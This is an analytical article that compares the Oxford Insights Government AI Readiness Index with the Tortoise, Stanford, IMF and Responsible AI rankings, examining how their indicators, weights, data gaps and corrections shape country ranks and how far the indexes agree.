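# The Government AI Readiness Index compared with other national AI rankings

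## What Oxford Insights means by government AI readiness

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index (the Oxford index), a yearly ranking of national governments by how well they can put artificial intelligence to public use. Other organizations, including Tortoise Media, Stanford University and the International Monetary Fund, also compare countries on AI, but to answer different questions.

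The Oxford index is a composite index, which combines many separate measurements, called indicators, into a single score. One indicator may be a yes or a no (does the country have an AI strategy?), another a count of supercomputers, and another a percentage of households. Since these can't be averaged directly, the makers of a composite index first convert every indicator to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. They then group related indicators into pillars, give each pillar a score, and average the pillar scores. They also choose a weight for each indicator or pillar, which is the share of the final score it determines.

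An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose an index has two indicators, the percentage of public services available online and the number of large data centres. Country A has 90% of its services online and 10 data centres, and country B has 60% and 24. The percentages already run from 0 to 100. If the leading country has 40 data centres and scores 100, and the rest score in proportion, A gets 25 and B gets 60.

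| | Online services | Data centres | Total, weights 50/50 | Total, weights 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 25 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| Country B | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

B leads in one column and A leads in the next, although the facts about both countries are the same. Choosing weights means judging what matters, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the weights.

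### Three equal pillars, up to 2024

Until 2024 Oxford Insights asked how ready a government was to use AI in delivering public services. According to *Data Critique*, a data review on a University of California, Los Angeles site, the 2024 edition combined 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data and Infrastructure. The 2023 edition used 39 indicators and is the easiest to examine in detail, because Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023) lists all of them with their sources.

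The index groups its indicators into ten dimensions, and the dimensions into three pillars. Oxford Insights averaged the indicators within each dimension, then the dimensions within each pillar, then the three pillars. In 2023, China scored 77.32 for Government, 60.76 for Technology Sector and 74.75 for Data and Infrastructure. The plain average of these scores is 70.94, which put China 16th of 193 governments.

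The index converted most indicators to a common scale by subtracting the indicator's lowest value from the country's value, then dividing by the difference between the indicator's highest and lowest values. The lowest value was normally zero, and the highest was either the best possible score or the best that any country had reached. For eight very lopsided indicators, such as the numbers of supercomputers and of AI companies worth over a billion dollars, the index first took a logarithm, log(1 + x), which narrows the gap between a country far in the lead and the rest. If the leader had 150 supercomputers and another country had 5, the second country would score about 3 out of 100 without the logarithm and about 36 with it.

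Very few of the 39 indicators directly record policies or laws. Oxford Insights' researchers looked up whether each country had a national AI strategy and a national ethics framework, and a United Nations source supplied the state of data protection law. A larger group measures what a country has or produces, such as science and engineering graduates, AI research papers, research spending, trade in digital goods and households with internet access. Roughly half of the 39 come from other indexes, including the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index and the Network Readiness Index. Those sources may mix laws, surveys and statistics, so a single borrowed score can depend on many judgements that readers of the Oxford index don't see. None of the 39 counts AI systems at work in public services, which is defensible in a measure of readiness but means that a high rank in 2023 was not evidence of use.

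Missing data also affected the rankings. Oxford Insights ranked any country with values for more than half of the indicators, and usually filled in missing values with the average for countries in the same region and income group. Such estimates made up more than 40% of the data for 26 countries and territories, including Taiwan, which ranked 19th, and the Pacific island state of Nauru, which ranked 79th, five places above Rwanda. In the 2025 edition, which uses a different method, Nauru ranks 160th and Rwanda 74th.

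The best-known criticism of the Oxford index concerns an early version. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, an April 2023 paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Holland Michel objected to using open data, mobile phones and internet use as signs of how much material a country has for building AI. He argued that collecting data is cheap compared with turning it into something useful. A medical system needs records that resemble the patients it will serve, and a national total of phone subscriptions does not show whether a country has them. He also criticised how the index was built. By his count, it had just ten indicators, all weighted equally, and seven were taken directly from other indexes. Whether a country had an AI strategy counted for as much as its rate of internet use. Holland Michel cites the 2021 edition elsewhere in the paper, but it is not clear that the count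 of ten refers to that edition.

The edition published later in 2023 addresses part of this. It has nearly four times as many indicators, and the share borrowed from other indexes is closer to half than to 70%. Its weighting was arguably worse. Oxford Insights described all indicators, dimensions and pillars as equally weighted. Each averaging step did use equal weights, but because the groups differed in size, the indicators did not count equally toward the total score. The AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, which was one of four in the Government pillar, so it made up a quarter of a third of the total, or 8.3%. Household internet access was one of five indicators in one of its pillar's three dimensions, so it made up 2.2%. The yes-or-no indicator for a strategy document therefore counted almost four times as much as internet access, which Chatham House had thought an odd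 match for it.

New Zealand, for example, had no national AI strategy in 2023 and ranked 49th with 60.18 points. Raising its score on the strategy indicator from 0 to 100 would have added 8.33 points and lifted it to 25th if other countries' scores had not changed. The index also still counted phone subscriptions and household internet access, which Holland Michel had questioned, under data availability.

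### Six pillars in 2025

Oxford Insights completely redesigned the index for the 2025 edition, which assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for the change. Public services are only one way AI reaches people, since governments also buy it, fund it and promote it in schools, hospitals and businesses. Governments also have to limit AI's harms and manage an economic transition, and those that consult the index want advice on all of this. The new version covers 195 countries and has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars.

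Policy Capacity measures whether a government has a clear national AI policy, puts resources behind it and takes part in international cooperation. Of the pillars, it appears to depend most on published documents. Eighteen countries score exactly zero, and many others share the same few values, such as 4.00, 11.50 and 23.00, as one would expect when researchers mark documents against a checklist. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all score 100, yet Serbia ranks 40th overall and Egypt 52nd.

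The Governance pillar covers the principles and rules that protect people's rights as AI spreads, and whether the public sector applies them to itself. Much of the evidence for this pillar, too, must be written rules, though Iida and colleagues accept voluntary guidance as well as law. The AI Infrastructure pillar covers computing capacity, the technical systems around it, and data of usable quality.

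Public Sector Adoption comes closest to the old question. Iida and colleagues write that a government does well if its digital policy encourages trials of AI and it expands the successful ones, "demonstrating this through its e-government delivery capabilities". Good e-government suggests that a state could run AI services, but it doesn't measure how many the state runs. Estonia, long known for digital government, has the highest score at 99.63.

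Development and Diffusion measures the national AI industry, the supply of skilled people, and how far AI has spread among researchers and businesses. These are mostly outcomes, many of them produced by companies and universities. Resilience covers how a government handles the social, economic and environmental strains of AI and watches for new threats to safety and security. It appears to mix real conditions with plans and memberships. Kenya ranks 68th overall but 18th on Resilience. In their chapter on Africa, Iida and colleagues mention national strategies' commitments to monitor risk and Kenya's membership in an international network of AI safety institutes.

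Oxford Insights' report does not list the 69 indicators, so readers cannot use it to sort them one by one, as they could in 2023. It also does not state the weights. However, the published scores are enough to rule out a simple average, for example by comparing Denmark's scores with China's.

| 2025 edition, January 2026 version | Denmark | China |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 92.50 | 92.50 |
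| AI Infrastructure | 59.51 | 78.36 |
| Governance | 94.02 | 91.14 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 85.26 | 49.02 |
| Development and Diffusion | 58.91 | 74.67 |
| Resilience | 90.01 | 77.34 |
| Simple mean of the six | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Published rank | 11th | 8th |

The six pillars cannot count equally towards a country's total score. If they did, Denmark would finish almost three points ahead of China, but it finishes three places behind. The totals that Iida and colleagues report for other countries also suggest unequal weights. For example, the United Kingdom's six pillars average 80.9, but its published score is 77.75. China leads Denmark only on infrastructure and development, so any weighting that puts China ahead must give those two pillars more than an equal share, or give adoption and resilience less.

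The choice moves countries a long way. A simple average of the six pillars would put Denmark 5th in the world and China 12th.

Chatham House's criticisms of the number of indicators and of equal weighting, at least between pillars, are therefore no longer fair. A graded policy score has also replaced the single yes-or-no score for having a strategy. The objection that readiness is ambiguous and can only be measured through proxies still applies, and the broader question asked in 2025 probably makes measurement harder, since public benefit is no easier to observe than readiness. Readers of the 2023 edition could also work out that a strategy was worth 8.3% of the total score, but they cannot do this with the 2025 report.

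### The December error

Oxford Insights released the 2025 results on 22 December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026, noting that the earlier publication "included incorrect scores and rankings". Every 2025 figure above comes from the corrected version.

Some of the changes were large enough to overturn newspapers' conclusions about the results. The South Korean outlet Asia Business Daily, in *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025), reported that South Korea had dropped from 3rd to 8th while China rose to 6th, and drew lessons about South Korea's weak computing infrastructure. After the correction, South Korea was 5th and China 8th, and South Korea's infrastructure score had risen from 63.37 to 68.21. France also moved up to 2nd, trading places with the United Kingdom.

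The shifts were bigger further down the table. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the Philippines' rank as 49th, but the January table lists it as 43rd. The text of the corrected report still says the country rose seven places, which matches the withdrawn rank, not the new one. Egypt hardly moved. Middle East AI News, in *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*, reported its rank as 51st, one place above its corrected position.

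Türkiye's figures suggest that the error lay in three of the six pillars. *Türkiye strengthens global AI readiness ranking* (Shiraliyeva, 2026) gives the December scores, which match the January ones exactly for Policy Capacity, Governance and Public Sector Adoption. In the January version, Infrastructure rose from 51.08 to 52.76 and Development and Diffusion from 42.70 to 45.70, while Resilience fell from 50.93 to 47.27. Türkiye dropped from 48th to 53rd. Because a correction of a few points in half the pillars moved a mid-table country five places, differences of that size between neighbours in the table deserve little weight.

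### China's rise from 23rd to 8th

China was 16th in the 2023 edition, 23rd in 2024 and 8th in the corrected 2025 edition. Some of the latest rise may reflect real progress, but between the 2024 and 2025 editions Oxford Insights also changed the index's question, pillars, indicators and weights, and expanded it from 188 countries to 195. Spain rose from 31st to 13th and Singapore fell from 2nd to 7th between the same editions, though their governments are unlikely to have changed that much in twelve months. Separating China's progress from the effects of the new method would require applying the old method to the new data, or the new method to the old data. The recalculation with equal pillars hints at the size of those effects, since the choice of weights alone changes China's 2025 rank by four places.

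Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to a growing body of evidence about China, but write that its position still "likely understates its true capabilities". They argue that outsiders see little of what the Chinese government is doing and have restricted access to data on deployment, and that China's technology industry runs largely apart from Western platforms. China's score for Public Sector Adoption is consistent with this explanation. At 49.02, it is the lowest in the top ten by almost 20 points, and foreign researchers would find it hard to observe how the government uses AI internally. However, the low score could also mean that adoption really is low.

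The evidence they cite for a higher place mostly concerns China's national strength in AI. They point to China's research output, which in 2024 matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, to models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, to Huawei's chips, and to more than $140 billion of state investment in semiconductors. Much less of this evidence concerns how well a government uses AI to benefit the public, which is what the ranking is supposed to measure, and the index already ranks China second in the world on Development and Diffusion. Showing that the index understates China's readiness would require evidence from Chinese hospitals, schools and government offices.

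Oxford Insights has invited governments to submit evidence for a 2026 edition, but as of early December 2026 the corrected 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

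## What the Tortoise, Stanford, IMF and Responsible AI measures count

The four other publishers set out to measure different things. *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025), a Portulans Institute survey, sorts AI indexes into two groups. One covers the development and adoption of AI, and includes the Oxford index and Stanford's country ranking. The other covers governance, ethics and democratic values. Portulans places the Tortoise index in both.

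The name of a pillar can be a poor guide to its contents, so readers need to look at the individual inputs to know what a score means. In 2024, Stanford's Responsible AI pillar counted papers submitted to academic conferences. The IMF's Regulation and Ethics dimension contains nothing about AI rules.

### The Tortoise index

Tortoise Media, a British news publisher, ranks countries by their AI capacity, including what companies and universities contribute. The fifth edition of its index, from September 2024, covers 83 countries, up from 62 in 2023, as SecurityInformed reported at the launch. loveMONEY's *The world's AI superpowers, ranked* reports 122 indicators, grouped into three pillars and seven sub-pillars. The Implementation pillar covers talent, infrastructure and the operating environment, meaning regulation and public attitudes. Innovation covers research and development. Investment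 covers commercial activity and government strategy, so a government's plans for AI make up one of the seven sub-pillars.

Some indicators measure scale, meaning a country's total AI activity, and others measure intensity, meaning that activity relative to population or economy. Tortoise combines the two in one ranking, which can raise a small country's position considerably. The invented countries below differ only in population and number of AI specialists. Each score is a percentage of the leading country's figure.

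| | Population | AI specialists | Specialists per million people | Scale score | Intensity score | Total, weights 50/50 | Total, weights 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 250 million | 100,000 | 400 | 100 | 40 | 70.0 | 94.0 |
| Medium | 80 million | 20,000 | 250 | 20 | 25 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Small | 5 million | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 52.5 | 14.5 |

The small country has a quarter as many specialists as the medium one, but it scores more than twice as high when the weight is split evenly. It stays ahead as long as intensity gets more than a sixth of the weight. Dividing by the size of the economy instead of the population would tend to favour poorer countries, where a modest number of specialists is large relative to national income.

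A small country can therefore rank high in the Tortoise index without having much AI talent, computing power or investment in absolute terms.

Tortoise's 122 indicators may not be 122 separate facts about each country. In *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) compared the Tortoise index with their own Stanford ranking and noted that some publishers count a total and its per-person version as two indicators. An index that mixes scale and intensity could reach a high count that way. Fattorini and colleagues also list Tortoise's data as not publicly available, and object that it includes general measures such as total public spending on research. They run a competing ranking, but the lack of public data matters to anyone who wants to recalculate a Tortoise score.

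### Stanford's report and Stanford's ranking

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes both a report and a ranking, and the press sometimes confuses them. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) attributes the ranking to Stanford's "Global AI Index report", a name that combines those of Stanford's report and Tortoise's index.

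The Stanford AI Index is an annual report that compares countries on many measures without weighting them or combining them into an overall score. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition, with nine chapters that range from research and technical performance to medicine and public opinion. The report puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China led in the number of publications and patents, and South Korea led in patents per person. The United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%, compared with 64% in the United Arab Emirates.

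The Stanford vibrancy ranking comes from an online tool. Fattorini and colleagues define vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country. Their 2024 version covered 36 countries, of which South Africa was the only one in Africa. It used 42 indicators, nearly all specific to AI, grouped into eight pillars. The team normally required data for 70% of the indicators, averaged over three years, but admitted six countries that fell short, including Russia, Saudi Arabia and Estonia, because it considered them strategically important. It replaced each missing value with the median for all the countries.

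The tool puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, takes a weighted average within each pillar, then a weighted average of the pillars. If p is a country's score on a pillar and W the weight of that pillar, the total is

V = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W₈p₈) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W₈)

Each weight can be anything from 0 to 10. The 2024 defaults were as follows.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total | Typical inputs |
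|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | Papers, patents, notable AI models |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | Private investment, new companies, hiring |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | Supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | National strategy, laws passed, mentions in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Submissions to six academic conferences |
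| Education | 2 | 5.7% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Volume and tone of social media posts |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | Balance of women and men among AI talent |

Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median. The team considered data quality as well as the importance of each subject. It regarded education and responsible AI as relatively important, but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. Three of the 42 indicators got a weight of zero for the same reason.

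The default weights produce some odd results. Multiplying an indicator's share of its pillar by the pillar's share of the total gives a weight of 4.4% for having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator. That is less than the 8.3% it had in the 2023 Oxford index, but more than the 3.7% for the number of notable AI models a country produces or the 3.6% for total private investment in AI, two of the clearest signs of a strong AI industry.

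Stanford scales its indicators much as Oxford Insights did in 2023, but without taking logarithms, so when one country is far ahead on an indicator, the others get very few points. The United States produced 61 notable models in 2023 and China produced 15. If the lowest count was zero, China earned about 25 points out of 100 for its models. With the logarithm that Oxford Insights used for skewed counts, it would have earned about 67. The United States led the 2023 vibrancy ranking with 70.06 points to China's 40.17, and part of that gap comes from Stanford's decision not to use logarithms.

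Users who disagree with the weights can change them with a slider for any pillar or indicator. Setting research and development to zero, for instance, raises the economy's share of the total from 22.9% to 32% and that of policy and governance from 11.4% to 16%. This is more open than anything Oxford Insights or Tortoise offers, but it makes a vibrancy rank hard to interpret unless it is quoted with the weights used.

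The tool can also show results per person. In the 2024 version, Luxembourg led the per-person ranking for 2023 with 46.84 points, followed by Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29. Stanford therefore lists scale and intensity separately, while Tortoise combines them. The separation is incomplete because several indicators in Stanford's standard ranking, such as the concentration of AI talent and the net migration of people with AI skills, are already relative to the number of LinkedIn members in a country. This is how Luxembourg came third in the standard version of Stanford's separate economic score, with 26.25 points to China's 27.09.

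Stanford released a newer version in November 2025. It extends the data through 2024 and streamlines the indicators (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, 2025). AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that scored indicators fell from 42 to 23 and pillars from eight to seven, with education, workforce and diversity merged into a Talent pillar. The United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025). India came next with 21.59, ahead of South Korea with 17.24 and the United Kingdom with 16.64.

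The 2024 version ranked the United Kingdom 3rd and India 4th for 2023, but the 2025 version, according to Daily Excelsior, ranked them 6th and 7th for that same year. Because the year is the same, the difference must come from the new method or revisions to the data. India's "four-place climb" in the news reports is correct within the new version, but comparing the two published lists shows a rise of one place. The tool still covers 36 countries. Stanford HAI promised an update by the end of 2026, and as of early December the 2025 version appears to be the latest.

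A high vibrancy score doesn't mean that people and organizations in a country use AI widely. The United States ranks first in vibrancy but 24th in the use of generative AI. Fattorini and colleagues considered adding the percentage of businesses that use AI, but found that the surveys covered too few countries.

### The IMF index

The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* measures how well prepared an economy is to adopt AI, not to invent it. It covers 174 economies as of 2023 and scores each from 0 to 1. The score is the simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure; human capital and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. Each dimension is the simple average of its own indicators.

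The IMF rescales its indicators much as Oxford Insights did in 2023, except that a score of zero always means the lowest value found in any economy. If internet use ranges from 10 to 100 users per 100 people, an economy with 64 users per 100 people gets a score of (64 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 0.60.

The documentation lists 29 inputs, and very few have anything to do with AI in particular:

- Digital infrastructure has ten, including broadband subscriptions, fixed telephone lines, the cost of internet access and the reliability of the post.
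- Human capital and labour market policies has eleven, such as years of schooling, science graduates, firms' freedom to set wages, and social protection.
- Innovation and economic integration has six, among them research spending, bank credit to the private sector, tariffs and the free movement of capital and people.
- Regulation and ethics has two. One is how well the law adapts to digital business models, and the other combines the effectiveness of government with citizens' voice in it.

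Only one of the 29 inputs, a United Nations measure of research papers and patents in "frontier technologies", refers to AI. It is one of six inputs in one of four dimensions, so it determines about 4% of the score.

The IMF gives a reason for each of the others. Low tariffs, for instance, help a country get AI technology from abroad, and a reliable postal service depends on logistics and skilled workers that AI adoption also needs. These reasons are plausible, and general statistics exist for many countries where nobody has counted AI companies or AI specialists. But much the same list could measure readiness for online shopping or cloud computing. A high score doesn't show that a country has an AI policy, an AI industry or any AI in use.

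As in the 2023 Oxford index, equal averaging gives the inputs unequal weights. If every listed input counts equally within its dimension, fixed telephone lines make up 2.5% of the score and each of the two regulation inputs makes up 12.5%. Both regulation inputs come from surveys of perceptions, as do eight of the other 27. Partly for this reason, the IMF says the index should serve as a guide to where a country could improve, "rather than being used for ranking purposes".

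The IMF tested its weights by recalculating the index with principal component analysis, a statistical technique that weights indicators according to how they vary together, and reports equivalent results. The test changed the weights within each dimension but still added the four dimensions equally. Reweighting also cannot show whether the inputs were the right ones for measuring preparedness for AI.

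The latest revision of the documentation, in December 2024, removed the overall scores of nine economies that had less than a quarter of the data for one of the dimensions. It added no newer data. One of the nine was Taiwan, where a single company, TSMC, makes almost all of the world's leading AI chips. Stanford's ranking also omits Taiwan, and the 2023 Oxford index relied heavily on estimates for it.

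### The Responsible AI index

The Global Center on AI Governance, in South Africa, asks what countries are doing to make sure people develop and use AI responsibly and with respect for human rights. Few international statistics exist on this, so the centre collects its own evidence. An expert in each country answers a common questionnaire and supports the answers with documents.

Local experts can read laws and official notices that never appear in English, and may know that an agency founded two years ago still has no staff. A researcher in another country, searching online, would probably miss both. But experts may differ in how hard they search and how strictly they judge evidence. If one accepts a draft guideline and another insists on a final text, two countries with identical policies will get different scores. Central review can reduce this inconsistency, but it can't easily find a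 document the expert overlooked.

The first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries and 19 topics, including data protection, gender equality and public procurement. For each topic, the experts looked for government frameworks, other government actions, and work by universities, companies and civil society groups. A country could therefore gain points from the work of universities and civil society groups on a topic its government had done nothing on.

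A framework is a written law, policy or guideline, and implementation is evidence that someone is carrying it out. If a country passes a law requiring public agencies to assess the risks of any AI system they use in welfare decisions, the text of the law is evidence of a framework. Evidence of implementation would be the assessments themselves, a regulator with a budget, or a penalty for an agency that ignored the law. The government actions in the 2024 edition included some evidence of this kind, but an action can be unconnected to any rule. For example, a training course for officials shows that a government is active but reveals little about whether it enforces its laws.

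The 2026 edition, which covers 135 countries across three pillars and five dimensions, separates frameworks from implementation more clearly. This is useful because countries with the same average can have different problems. In an invented example, a country scoring 90 for frameworks and 20 for implementation has the same average as one scoring 60 and 50, but the first has a problem with enforcement and the second needs better laws. The other publishers' measures distinguish frameworks from implementation much less well. Stanford, for example, counts AI laws passed, so a law that nobody enforces adds as much to its count as one that changes how companies behave.

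The evidence for the 2026 edition dates from November 2023 to September 2025, so the scores describe a period that ended more than a year ago. Italy passed a national AI law in the last month of that period, too late for any evidence of how it works in practice. A low implementation score for such a country may only mean that its law is new. The change of structure also makes a rise or fall since 2024 an unreliable sign of progress or decline.

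A high score on this index means that an expert found evidence of rules and of efforts to apply them. It doesn't show that the country's AI systems are safe or fair, which would require evidence about the systems and the people they affect. The index also doesn't measure AI capacity, so a country with hardly any AI industry could score well.

| Measure | Question | Coverage | Main inputs | How the score is built | Edition |
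|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford index | How far can the government harness AI to benefit the public? | 195 countries | 69 indicators of policy, infrastructure, adoption and resilience | Six pillars, unequal weights | 2025, corrected January 2026 |
| Tortoise index | How much AI capacity does the country have? | 83 countries | 122 indicators of talent, research, investment and strategy | Three pillars, mixing scale and intensity | September 2024 |
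| Stanford vibrancy ranking | How much AI activity is there? | 36 countries | 23 indicators, such as papers, models and investment | Weighted average of seven pillars; users can change the weights | November 2025, data to 2024 |
| IMF index | How prepared is the economy to adopt AI? | 174 economies | 29 mostly general inputs, such as broadband, schooling and tariffs | Simple average of four dimensions | 2023 data, revised December 2024 |
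| Responsible AI index | What is the country doing to make AI responsible? | 135 countries | Documents gathered by local experts | Three pillars and five dimensions, separating framework from implementation | 2026, evidence to September 2025 |

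## Where the rankings agree and where they diverge

The United States ranks first on three of the five measures and third on another. Most other countries' ranks vary widely across the measures.

| | Oxford index, 2025 (195 countries) | Tortoise index, 2024 (83) | Stanford vibrancy ranking, November 2025 (36) | IMF index, 2023 data (174) | Responsible AI index, 2026 (135) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
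| United States | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 21st–34th |
| China | 8th | 2nd | 2nd | 29th | 41st–47th |
| India | 27th | 10th | 3rd | 65th or 72nd | below 41st |
| Singapore | 7th | 3rd | below 3rd | 1st | 40th–46th |
| Estonia | 21st | 32nd | 32nd (2024 version) | 5th | 10th |
| Kyrgyz Republic | 119th | – | not covered | – | 23rd–36th |

A dash means that no rank is given. Most of the Tortoise and IMF ranks come from *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a working paper that compares seven indexes. It lists India as 65th on the IMF index, though India's rank is often reported as 72nd. The IMF gives each country a score, which is 0.49 for India. Many countries in the middle have similar scores, so small differences in how people sort them can shift a rank by several places.

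The ranges in the last column are calculated because the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* gives world ranks for only the first 15 countries, plus scores for the leaders in each region. Whitehead's (2026) *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* puts Nigeria 38th with 45.93 points, and Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* puts Jordan 49th with 40.46. Singapore scored 45.21 and China 43.58, so both must rank between Nigeria and Jordan.

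Ranks from lists of different lengths should also be compared with care. Estonia is 32nd on both the Tortoise index and the 2024 Stanford ranking, but it is ahead of 51 countries on the first and only four on the second.

### Why the same country lands in different places

India's rankings vary mostly because of its size. Stanford counts a country's total AI activity on many indicators, and India, which has a very large number of programmers, ranks third, ahead of Singapore, Japan and Germany, according to The Hitavada's *India* (2025). The Free Press Journal reports that India also ranks first for the spread of AI skills and for AI hiring, and second for AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The IMF relies on general statistics such as years of schooling and broadband lines per 100 inhabitants, so a country can have one of the world's largest AI workforces and still score poorly.

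Size only partly explains India's results, though. India ranks only 25th on Oxford Insights' Development and Diffusion pillar, which covers a subject close to Stanford's. The two publishers must be using quite different evidence about the same industry.

Estonia is the reverse case. It has about 1.4 million people, so it produces few AI papers, models or large companies and scores poorly on measures based on national totals. But it does well on the IMF's per-person statistics and has the highest Public Sector Adoption score in the Oxford index.

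The Kyrgyz Republic is the hardest to explain. It scores 51.64 on the Responsible AI index, second in Asia behind Japan and almost twice the Global South average of 27, but ranks 119th on the Oxford index. (AKIpress' *Kyrgyzstan ranks 116th in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026) gives the rank from before the correction.) The gap is partly because the Responsible AI index doesn't measure AI capacity. But the two publishers also disagree about the country's rules. Oxford Insights scores governance separately, and on that pillar the Kyrgyz Republic gets 30.98, against 78.30 for Singapore and 91.14 for China.

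One possible reason is that Oxford Insights credits 15 researchers for 195 countries, and they could easily miss a Kyrgyz law or decree that the Responsible AI index's local expert found. The expert may also have scored generously. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare the documents behind each score.

China's and Singapore's results are easier to explain from what the Responsible AI index measures. One of its three pillars is civil society engagement, where China's restrictions on independent organizations probably lower its score. The index also covers topics such as workers' rights, gender and the public disclosure of government algorithms. Singapore relies heavily on voluntary guidance. Oxford Insights accepts such guidance alongside law, while the Global Center on AI Governance distinguishes more sharply between enforceable and voluntary rules.

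### The leaders on responsible AI

| Responsible AI index, 2026 | Country | Oxford rank, 2025 | Oxford Governance score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norway | 10 | 94.02 |
| 2 | Italy | 25 | 85.77 |
| 3 | Ireland | 17 | 94.57 |
| 4 | France | 2 | 90.00 |
| 5 | Netherlands | 4 | 94.19 |
| 6 | Germany | 6 | 91.17 |
| 7 | United Kingdom | 3 | 92.27 |
| 8 | Slovenia | 36 | 72.50 |
| 9 | Latvia | 51 | 82.35 |
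| 10 | Estonia | 21 | 90.00 |
| 11 | Brazil | 22 | 78.18 |
| 12 | Spain | 13 | 87.98 |
| 13 | Greece | 42 | 75.53 |
| 14 | Chile | 50 | 53.54 |
| 15 | Bulgaria | 59 | 71.25 |

Only five of Oxford's top ten are among the 15 countries, namely France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and Norway. The five missing countries, the United States, South Korea, Singapore, China and Australia, are all outside Europe. Eleven of the 15 belong to the European Union, whose AI Act gives every member a binding AI law, however small its AI industry. That probably helps Latvia, Greece and Bulgaria, which are all far down the Oxford table.

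The last column shows much more agreement than the overall ranks do. Ireland has the highest Governance score of all 195 countries in the Oxford index, and the Netherlands has the second highest. Italy is 25th overall in the index but scores 85.77 on governance. Chile is the clear exception. The United States leads the index because of its infrastructure and industry, but its Governance score of 82.50 is slightly below those of Ukraine and the Philippines.

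### Levy Yeyati's correlations

Statisticians use correlation, a number from −1 to 1, to measure how closely two indexes agree overall. It is 1 if the countries' scores on the two indexes lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling straight line.

Levy Yeyati calculated correlations between the scores of seven indexes, including the five compared here. The other two are Going Digital, a set of general measures of digitalization from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance in up to 40 countries. The third column below converts each correlation into the chance that both indexes would put two randomly chosen countries in the same order. This conversion is rough because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

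| Pair | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 | 88% |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 | 84% |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 | 60% |
| Tortoise and OECD | 0.05 | 52% |
| Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 | 35% |
| Average, five indexes | 0.47 | 66% |
| Average, seven indexes | 0.33 | 61% |

Levy Yeyati, who writes the average correlations as 47% and 33%, overstates the disagreement in concluding that rankings "often disagree as much as they agree". Two unrelated indexes would put a pair of countries in the same order half the time, while two with a correlation of 0.47 do so about two times in three.

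The rankings fall into two groups. Oxford Insights and the IMF measured general conditions such as connectivity, education and the quality of government, while Tortoise and Stanford measure AI industries and research. A country's rank in one group only weakly predicts its rank in the other.

### How far to trust the figures

The averages depend on which indexes are included. The five behind the 47% figure include the OECD's, which isn't about AI, and exclude the Responsible AI index. Four of the ten pairs among those five involve the OECD index. The average over all 21 pairs is lower, which implies that the 11 pairs added by the AGILE and Responsible AI indexes average only about 0.20.

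Something similar affects Levy Yeyati's finding that indexes disagree even when they measure the same thing. He reports an average correlation of 0.58 between six measures of innovation and research. The six include the IMF's dimension for innovation and economic integration, which covers tariffs and bank credit, and the OECD's general innovation measure. Without those two, the average of his figures rises to 0.69.

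Each correlation is also based on a different set of countries. Oxford and the IMF have well over 100 in common, while any pair involving Stanford has at most 36. Stanford chose most of its countries because they had enough AI activity to measure, so it leaves out the poorest countries, which tend to score low on everything. Leaving them out usually lowers a correlation, so the 0.32 between the IMF and Stanford might be much higher if Stanford covered 170 countries. Levy Yeyati warns that correlations from samples of different sizes aren't directly comparable, but his averages give each pair the same weight.

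He correlated the scores rather than the ranks, so extreme values have a lot of influence. In the 2024 Tortoise index the United States scores 100, China 54 and the United Kingdom 30. Two indexes that both put the United States far ahead will correlate well even if they disagree about many of the other countries. Correlating the ranks too would have shown how much the extreme scores affect the result.

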